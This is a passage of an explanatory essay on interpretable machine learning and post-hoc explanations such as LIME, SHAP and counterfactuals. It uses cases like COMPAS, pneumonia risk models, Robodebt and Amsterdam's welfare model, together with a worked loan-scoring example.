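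COMPAS's secrecy is harder to defend because the tool predicted no better than a simple open model. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. Their average accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also built a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

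The vendor, by then renamed equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to assess risk. It said most of them are for assessing what help a defendant needs. The correction is fair, but it does not explain why two features did as well as COMPAS.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated and extended the experiment. They suspected that the original design had inflated the human participants' accuracy by telling them after every case whether they had been right, which judges rarely learn. The researchers also tested predictions of arrests for violent crime, which are much less common.

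| Accuracy | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | New arrest for violence (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People, without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Researchers' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |

Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would also be right 89% of the time, so the 89% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A better test is how well people and models rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues ran this test with data from another state, where 9% of people returned to prison, and used 15 facts about each person instead of five. The half that participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison, while the half that the researchers' own model ranked as riskiest included 80%.

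These results support using statistics but not secrecy. The researchers' model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as Ana's lender does, so it could use the extra facts without becoming a black box. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) found that simple tables and other readable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes, and better than COMPAS, in data from Florida and Kentucky.

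### How readable models work

Ana's lender uses a scoring system, in which each feature is worth a whole number of points. Developers can choose the points by hand or have a training program search combinations of small whole numbers for the set that predicts best, with a limit on the number of features. Even if the search is very complicated, the resulting scoring system is short enough to fit on a card.

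A model can also be a short rule. Rudin and colleagues give one that predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three past offences, for men aged 19 or 20, and for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three past offences. They don't recommend using it, but readers can see exactly what it does and may object that it treats men and women differently.

Points are crude when risk changes gradually, as it does with age. An additive model uses curves instead:

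g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Here y is the outcome, such as whether a patient dies, and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability, p. The x's are the features, and b is a starting value. The curve f1 gives how much the first feature adds or subtracts at each of its values, and the other curves do the same for the other features. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

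The explainable boosting machine is a popular type of additive model. Its training program cycles repeatedly through the features, each time slightly adjusting that feature's curve to reduce the remaining error. The model can also include a few pairs of features that matter in combination. After training, people can inspect every curve and redraw any that look wrong.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data contained a strange rule, that asthma lowered the risk of death.

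The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, which had probably picked up the same pattern and might have picked up others that nobody could see.

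Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model on the records of about 14,000 patients, and the asthma effect showed up again, this time as a term they could edit. The model was also accurate. It gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

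To see how an edit works, suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −2.5, a patient's age adds 1.0 and low blood pressure adds 0.8. The total is −0.7, which means a 33% risk of death. If the patient also has asthma and the model subtracts 0.6 for it, the total falls to −1.3 and the risk to 21%. A doctor who spots this can set the asthma term to zero, which brings the risk back up to 33%. The true risk without intensive care may be higher still, but we cannot tell how much higher from the records because so many patients with asthma received extra care.

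If asthma were deleted from the data before training, features such as wheezing could stand in for it, as postcodes can for ethnicity, and doctors would be less likely to notice.

Readability helped here because the people reading the model knew how hospitals treat asthma. Someone without medical knowledge might have seen the same term and not recognized the problem. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed it either, since the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care.

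### The case for abandoning black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who led the COMPAS reanalysis, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful to a black box. If one were, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know which kind of case theirs is.

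Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models often need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as income or the number of past arrests. For many such datasets, a great many models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple. Developers therefore have good reason to look for a simple model, though they may not find one.

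She proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Ana's lender would then have to show what it gained by using anything more complicated than its formula.

Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But black boxes have also been improving. In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which beat the leading earlier methods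 on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Where a model like that predicts clearly better, insisting on a readable one means accepting more errors, which in medicine could include missed diagnoses.

The argument is weakest for images and text. One pixel of an X-ray means almost nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless, and simple models do much worse than neural networks. Rudin proposes building networks that people can partly follow, such as ones that classify a picture by how closely its parts resemble parts of known examples. People can then see which parts the network matched, though not always why it matched them.

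Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanations but thinks that many fields can no longer choose a readable model instead, because a decision tree cannot do what a large language model does. Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a readable map of how facts affect one another's probabilities. In a benefits claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and employment status from the documents, and the network, which experts would draw up in advance, would reason from them. Leonelli admits that translating ordinary language into the network's fixed categories is an unsolved problem. A claimant could check the reasoning and still lose money because the language model had misread a document.

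Another objection is that companies may be less willing to develop a model that rivals can copy. Rudin and colleagues concede that this is a reasonable ground for protecting trade secrets in general, but argue that criminal justice does not need such protection, because academics already build models that are just as good and cost the courts nothing.

### Readable systems that still did harm

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that anyone could do on paper. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the government used averages from those records to look for people it had overpaid.

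Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government then left it to the person to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The 2021 Federal Court judgment approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

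Many of those people did not know that averaging had produced their debts, so the scheme was partly opaque to them. But officials understood the method, and government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before the scheme began. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish such decisions, and the scheme continued for two more years. In Bovens's terms, a forum had examined the conduct and judged it unlawful, but the judgment had no consequences beyond the individual cases. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

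Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in June 2025. The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 features and left out nationality, gender and age. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, the developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap.

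The city then tried the model on real applications for about three months in 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also performed no better than the caseworkers it was meant to help. The city abandoned it that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

The developers found both biases by comparing error rates between groups, which they could also have done if the model had been a black box. The comparison required information about nationality and gender, which they had kept out of the model. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, objected to the city using an algorithm to look for suspects among people applying for help, however easy the algorithm was to read.

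## Explaining a decision by the weight of each input

Amsterdam's developers could look at their model's curves to see how much each feature counted. An organisation with a black box needs a separate method to estimate this. The best-known methods produce feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered one output, for example "your postcode lowered your score by 17.5 points". Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, work on almost any model. Developers find them useful, but an applicant or a court can conclude much less from them than the exact figures suggest.

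### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the black box with a simple model that only has to be accurate near one case. A short stretch of a curve is almost straight, and in the same way a complicated model may behave simply for people who closely resemble Ana. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make many variants of the case by changing some of its features.
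2. Run the black box on every variant and record the outputs.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are more like the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)], over all g in G.

Here x is the case, f is the black box, and G is the set of simple models. L is the error of a simple model g near x. To compute L, LIME squares the difference between the outputs of f and g for each variant z, multiplies it by a weight πₓ(z) that is larger the closer z is to x, and adds up the results. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. "Argmin" means that ξ(x) is the g with the smallest L + Ω(g).

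Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who sees this can tell that the model will do badly on other texts, a problem its accuracy score did not reveal.

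If the black box's output changes sharply even among very similar cases, no weighted sum will match it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the sum matches and giving users that figure with the explanation.

### Dividing up the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which starts from the average output for a reference group of people and divides the difference between that average and one person's output among the features. The division is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together.

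The idea is to take account of a person's features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. Because the change can depend on which features came earlier, SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

- **F** is the set of all features, and |F| is how many there are (three for Ana's lender).
- **S** is any set of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The sum Σ runs over all such sets, and |S| is the number of features in S.
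- **v(S)** is the model's average output when the features in S have this person's values and the rest have values from the reference group. This is the most widely used version of SHAP.
- **v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)** is the change from adding feature i to those in S.
- **The fraction** is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The sign ! means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

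Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of dividing the output that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes to give the feature a larger effect.

Suppose that 60% of applicants to Ana's lender have a stable income, 50% have been in their job for a long time and 30% live in the marked postcodes, and that these facts are independent. The lender then approves 65% of applicants. Considering Ana's postcode first lowers her chance of approval from 65% to 30%, while considering it last, after her income and tenure, lowers it from 70% to zero. Averaged over all six possible orders, her postcode contributes −48 percentage points, her short tenure −32 and her income +15, which together lower her chance from 65% to zero, a certain refusal.

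Ana's score is easier to divide because it is a plain sum, so the order of the features makes no difference. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between Ana's value and the average. For her income, this is 30 × (1 − 0.6) = +12. The table gives the full explanation and a second one that compares Ana only with applicants from the marked postcodes.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants from marked postcodes |
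|---|---|---|
| Average score (starting value) | 60.5 | 43 |
| Stable income | +12 | +12 |
| Short time in job | −10 | −10 |
| Postcode | −17.5 | 0 |
| Ana's score | 45 | 45 |

In the second column the postcode contributes nothing, because everyone in the reference group has the same one. The lender's model still takes 25 points off Ana's score for where she lives. Both columns are arithmetically correct. The first shows why Ana scored less than the average applicant, and the second shows why she scored slightly more than her average neighbour. If the lender sent her only the second, she would think that only her short time in the job had counted against her.

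### Methods that disagree

LIME and SHAP would give different explanations even for Ana. The lender's formula is already a weighted sum, so LIME, if it could use all three features, would recover the weights: +30 for her income, −25 for her postcode and −20 for her short tenure. Income has the largest effect in this explanation, but her postcode has the largest in the SHAP explanation that compares her with all applicants. Both are correct, because LIME measures how much the score would change if a fact about Ana changed, while SHAP measures how far each fact moves her score from the average.

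Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had seen explanations of the same prediction that disagreed. They were troubled when methods differed over which features mattered most, the order of those features or the direction of their effect, though they did not expect the numbers to match. One had seen an explanation in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted towards approving it.

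The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk levels from seven features. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of loan applicants, which has 20 features, and still more on news articles, where every word is a feature. However, LIME and SHAP largely agreed on which regions of a photograph mattered.

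In a separate survey, the researchers asked 25 people from universities and companies which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They often chose one because it came from a newer or more rigorous method, or because it fitted their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

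Choosing the explanation that fits one's intuition is risky when the aim is to find faults. The pneumonia researchers' most valuable finding was the seemingly absurd rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Someone who preferred the more plausible of two explanations might have discarded it.

Better methods could remove some of the disagreement but not all of it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Suppose income and tenure are highly correlated. One model may rely mainly on income, and an equally accurate model mainly on tenure. A faithful ranking would differ between the two models, so it would not be stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked.

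### From an attribution to the model's behaviour

People usually want an explanation to predict what the model would do in other circumstances. An applicant wants to know whether earning more would help, and an auditor wants to know whether the model responds to postcodes at all. As Ana's second explanation showed, a feature can have an effect even when its contribution is zero. A positive contribution also does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score.

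Suppose a model scores applicants using only their monthly income, and the average score is 50. If someone who earns 3,000 a month scores 60, SHAP assigns their income a contribution of +10, because the contributions must add up to the difference between that person's score and the average. The contribution is +10 whether earning slightly more would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

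*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalized this to any method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference from the average, and the method must treat each feature separately when the model's features don't interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, meet both conditions.

Suppose an auditor uses such an attribution to judge whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the auditor's guaranteed chance of detecting a response if there is one, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of finding none if there is none. For models as flexible as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

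specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The auditor could do just as well by tossing a coin, which gives 50% for each, because the attribution depends partly on how the model treats people in the reference group who are very unlike this applicant. One can always build a model that behaves in any chosen way near the applicant, and keep the attribution the same by adjusting how the model behaves far from the applicant.

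This result concerns what can be guaranteed, and does not show that SHAP is usually wrong. For weighted sums like the lender's, most attribution methods give the right answer. To test the methods in practice, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature had much effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

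Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it many times with small changes to the input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The calculation assumes a limit on how quickly the model's output can change as the input changes. A lender or an auditor with access to the model could run this check, but Ana could not.

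### Cues that nobody suspects

The words "Posting" and "Host" were easy to recognise as a fault once LIME had listed them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help users who do not know what to look for.

Researchers planted false cues in training images. In one dataset, a model had to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. When they added the tag to other X-rays, the model's answer usually changed to "pre-puberty", which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the tag. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background, and trained normal models for comparison.

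Four attribution methods produced maps of the parts of each image that mattered to the decision. If an X-ray had the tag on it, the maps highlighted the tag. But someone who didn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one, and the maps of those X-rays did not reliably reveal a problem. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

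The maps could also highlight the tag when the model did not use it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag, but they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a normal model that did not. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model was using it.

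Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a model that relied on a false cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, even among people the researchers had warned about false cues. Only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. They had received the warning and used a different kind of explanation, which tests how much a model relies on a concept the user names in advance.

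*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues, more optimistically, that some methods may be able to reveal unsuspected cues. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanations. Both studies concern neural networks, and a table with named columns is easier to check than an image. But a loan officer who reads "postcode: −17.5" won't be worried by the figure unless they know that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity.

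### When an explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum standard for useful explanations. An explanation should let the recipient rule out at least one way the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision alone rules out.

To make this exact, they begin with a set of models, F, which contains every model that the black box could be, given what the recipient already knows. When the recipient learns the output for their own case, they can discard every model that would have given a different output. The models that remain form the set F_predict. When they receive the explanation, they can also discard every model that would not fit it, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if

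Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0.

S is now a random sample of other cases, and F_predict|S is the list of every combination of outputs that models in F_predict could give for that sample. The symbol ⊊ means that the list on the left lacks at least one combination from the list on the right. Pr is the probability of drawing a sample for which this happens.

An explanation can rule out some models without telling a person anything about other people's cases. A decision tree divides cases into regions and gives every case in a region the same output, so the slope of its output is zero everywhere except at the borders. Someone who learns that the slope at their own case is zero can rule out trees with a border exactly there. But they learn nothing about anyone else, because a tree with that border moved very slightly would still fit the explanation and could give the same outputs for the whole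 sample.

How much an explanation reveals depends heavily on what the recipient already knows. Suppose Ana knows that the lender uses a weighted sum and knows the averages for all applicants. She can then work out the whole formula from the SHAP explanation that compares her with all applicants. Her income contributed +12 and is 0.4 above average, so its weight is 12 / 0.4 = 30, and she can find the other weights in the same way. The explanation that compares her with her neighbours would not reveal the postcode's weight, because they share her postcode and its contribution would be zero whatever the weight.

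Günther and colleagues proved that four kinds of explanation are uninformative if the model can be arbitrarily complex, though two of the four have one exception each.

| Explanation | Why it can be uninformative | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: the slope of the output at this case | The slope can change completely within a tiny distance, leaving the outputs for all sampled cases as they were | A limit on how steep the output is and how fast its slope changes |
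| SHAP | It depends only on the average output and on cases that share an exact value with this one, so a deep enough tree can fit it and still give any outputs for the sample | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor: a rule that covers this case, with the share of matching cases that get the same decision | The exceptions could be anywhere | A limit on the tree's depth, or a rule with no exceptions |
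| Counterfactual: another case that gets a different decision | It settles the decision for only one other point | A limit on the tree's depth, a limit on how fast the score changes (if the recipient also learns the other case's score), or a guarantee that no closer case gets a different decision |

Limiting a tree's depth works because a tree that applies at most K tests to each case has at most 2^K regions. In a large enough sample, matching the outputs can take up every region, so the tree can't also be adjusted to fit the explanation. Guaranteeing that a counterfactual is the closest case with a different decision works because everyone closer to the applicant must then get the same decision as the applicant. In practice, programs that find counterfactuals search for a close case but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

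Additive models have a readable form, but they still need a limit on how jagged their curves can be. Without that limit, SHAP was uninformative even for these models. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

This standard is strict because it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some models very unlikely. The standard is also lenient, since an explanation passes if it rules out anything at all about other cases, however little that helps the recipient.

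The results give some support to Rudin's case for simple models, but a model can be simple enough for an explanation to be informative even if people can't read the model itself. For example, a neural network with millions of weights could have an output that changes only slowly as its inputs change. The organisation would have to tell recipients the limit on how fast the output can change, and someone would have to check that the limit was correct.

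### When the lender supplies the explanation

These problems would arise even if everyone involved were trying to help. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that they become much worse when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A company developing a skin cancer detection tool wants doctors to understand the tool's mistakes, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has no similar incentive to help the applicant show that the refusal was discriminatory.

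The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model. Each choice affects the explanation, and for a complex model there is usually no single correct one to compare it with. In one of the researchers' examples, changing the reference group from everyone to one part of the population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another, much as Ana's postcode disappeared. In another, two models of diabetes patients agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations for the same patient even when the predictions matched.

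A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing a method and a reference group. It would need to do so before comparing how much banks rely on postcodes, because otherwise each bank could choose a comparison that made its own figure small. Each bank would still choose its own model, though, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that the bank should have chosen another with similar accuracy.

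Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations hide discrimination, a practice called fairwashing.

Bordt and colleagues considered whether an independent examiner could solve the problem by checking the explanations. To check that an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to run the model on cases of their choice. But with that access, they can test directly whether the model treats groups differently, and no longer need the bank's explanation. The researchers conclude that a society unwilling to give organisations any such discretion has to forbid black boxes for the decision in question.

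Direct testing also has limits. Bordt and colleagues say it is still unclear which legal requirements an examiner can check this way, and a thorough investigation of a large system may take more staff and money than the examiner has. An attribution may still suggest where to start, but the examiner would do better to compute it independently than to rely on the bank's.

### Explanations as leads for developers

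The strongest case for attributions comes from debugging, where the people who receive the explanation also control the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were closely correlated with the diagnosis, in both the training and test data. A model that relied on the ID numbers would therefore have looked accurate in testing, but a developer who saw "patient ID" at the top of an attribution would spot the fault immediately.

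A developer can also check a lead by removing the feature, retraining the model and seeing what changes. If the attribution was wrong, the developer has lost some time. Ana cannot test her explanation, and if it is wrong, she may spend months trying to change something that makes no difference to her score. Despite their criticism, Bordt and colleagues and Günther and colleagues both accept that attributions are useful for debugging and exploring data.

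*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats attributions as one of several signals that developers can use to check a model. It proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often, with a setting that controls how much agreement counts in training. Developers would then face fewer of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues found, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

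## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

An applicant who is refused a loan may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how her score breaks down. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have changed the decision. Ana's lender could write, "If you had been in your job longer, we would have given you the loan." She needs no training to understand this, and the lender can keep its formula secret. Counterfactuals have become the standard way to advise people on getting a better decision next time, but they are much less useful to someone who thinks the decision was a mistake.

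### Searching for a nearby case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), with the EU's data protection law in mind. They argued that an explanation should help a person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better one in future. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The EU's highest court has since drawn on the idea.

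A program finds the counterfactual by altering the person's data until the model gives the desired output, while keeping the changes as small as possible. In symbols, it looks for

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)].

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered version, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

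The distance d needs a common scale for features as different as pounds and years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of pounds to five times their years in the job, and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. Ben earns £30,000 and has been in his job for three years, so he scores 30 + 15 = 45. He could reach 60 with £15,000 more income or three more years in the job. Which change counts as smaller depends on how much income and years in the job vary among the people in the bank's data.

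| | Bank X (MAD: £10,000 and 1 year) | Bank Y (MAD: £10,000 and 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 more income | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three more years in the job | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Bank X would report the income and Bank Y the years, even though they use the same formula and are describing the same man.

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data were known to produce bias against Black students. The researchers asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted grade. Some early answers were impossible, such as a race of 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. After the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 and improved the distance measure, the method changed only the exam scores of the three white students, but it changed both the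 exam scores and the race of the two Black students.

The Black students' explanations were evidence that the network relied on race. A white student who read only his own explanation would have seen no sign of this, although the same network had assessed him. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves out a protected characteristic does not show that the model ignored it. They think large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

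### Two true statements about Ana

Either of two changes would have got Ana her loan. She would have scored 65 with a long tenure, or 70 with an unmarked postcode. The distance formula can't be used to determine which change is smaller, because it divides by each feature's median absolute deviation. For postcode that deviation is zero, since 70% of applicants live outside the marked postcodes. The lender therefore has to choose its own scale, and that choice determines which change is given as the explanation.

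If the lender reports her tenure, Ana learns that waiting would help, but not that her postcode counted against her. She may conclude that the refusal depended entirely on something within her control. If the lender reports her postcode, she has a reason to ask whether it stands in for ethnicity, but the explanation is of little practical use unless she can move. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints would report the tenure.

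Suppose the lender's records are wrong, and Ana has been in her job for years. Her score should have been 65. If the lender tells her that a long tenure would have got her the loan, she will spot the mistake at once. If it mentions only the postcode, its explanation is still true of the data it holds, but she will have no reason to suspect an error.

Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals can help people check for inaccurate data. But Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that such errors are more or less random, so nobody can ensure that the explanation will mention the inaccurate entry. Showing people the whole record and asking them to check it would be easier and more reliable.

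Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals. This would solve the problem for Ana, who has only two to choose from, but a model with hundreds of features may have thousands. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason. Günther and colleagues also proved that a counterfactual may reveal nothing about how a complex model treats anyone else.

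### Whether a person can get a different decision

Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision from the same model by changing their own situation. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, showed how to calculate whether someone has it:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

As before, x is the person's data. The changes to it are a, and f(x + a) = +1 means the model approves the changed application. A(x) contains only changes open to this person, so it could include gaining a doctorate but would exclude losing one or becoming younger. The cost measures how hard the changes are to make.

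The calculation either finds the easiest way for the person to get approval or proves that the person has no recourse. A search that fails to find a counterfactual doesn't prove this, because it may have missed one. The method works for models that add up weighted features, such as the one Ana's lender uses. Ustun and colleagues suggest sending each refused applicant a list of alternatives. In their example, a person could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open a savings account and a retirement account.

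People can lack recourse even when the model is simple and public. At Ana's lender, everyone can in principle reach 60 points by finding a stable income and staying in the job. If the lender raised its cut-off to 70, nobody in the marked postcodes could qualify without moving, because applicants there score only 65 even with both advantages. A lender could prevent this by using only features that people can change, but Ustun and colleagues note that fixed features may make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate. They want organisations to check how many people would have no recourse, and how hard it would be for the rest to change their outcome.

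### A change in the data and a change in a life

Bank X told Ben that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. He found a new job that paid that much, but his time in the job fell to zero, so he scored 45 + 0 = 45 and the bank refused him again. If he had stayed in his old job for two more years and got a £5,000 rise, he would have scored 35 + 25 = 60, and the bank would have approved him on £10,000 less than the figure it gave him.

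Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) use a similar case in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* to show that changing a feature in the data differs from acting in the world, because counterfactuals usually hold every other feature fixed while real actions often change several at once. They add that advice that helps someone get a loan can hurt her in other ways. For example, an applicant who stays in a job to lengthen her tenure may give up a better one with health insurance. Ji (2026) goes further in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objecting that recourse usually treats the goal, such as getting credit, as given and leaves out how people came to want it.

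The model may also behave in ways that applicants don't expect. It might score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so that someone who waits too long is worse off. Interest rates also differ between loans, so a lender could choose to tell applicants how to get the loan that earns it the most.

Researchers have answers to some of these objections. Huang and Grote describe work by Karimi and colleagues, who search for the easiest action that would change the decision, rather than the nearest data point that would. They use a causal model of how each action affects the other features. Such a model could have shown that a new job would reset Ben's tenure, but Wachter and colleagues consider building one extremely difficult.

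Lenders also retrain their models, so advice can go out of date while people are following it. Wachter and colleagues have suggested that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. If an applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve the loan, even if it had changed its model since. This would protect people who wait or save for years. It would not have helped Ben, because Bank X's statement assumed that everything except his income stayed the same.

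To give Ben advice that suits him, the bank would need to know about his health, his family and his plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on his privacy to respect his choices. The bank could instead let him explore the options himself with an interactive tool, but every answer from the tool would reveal a little more of the model. If Ana knew that her lender added up points for three yes-or-no features, she could work out the entire formula from her own score and three others. A company with a valuable model is unlikely to let people make many such queries.

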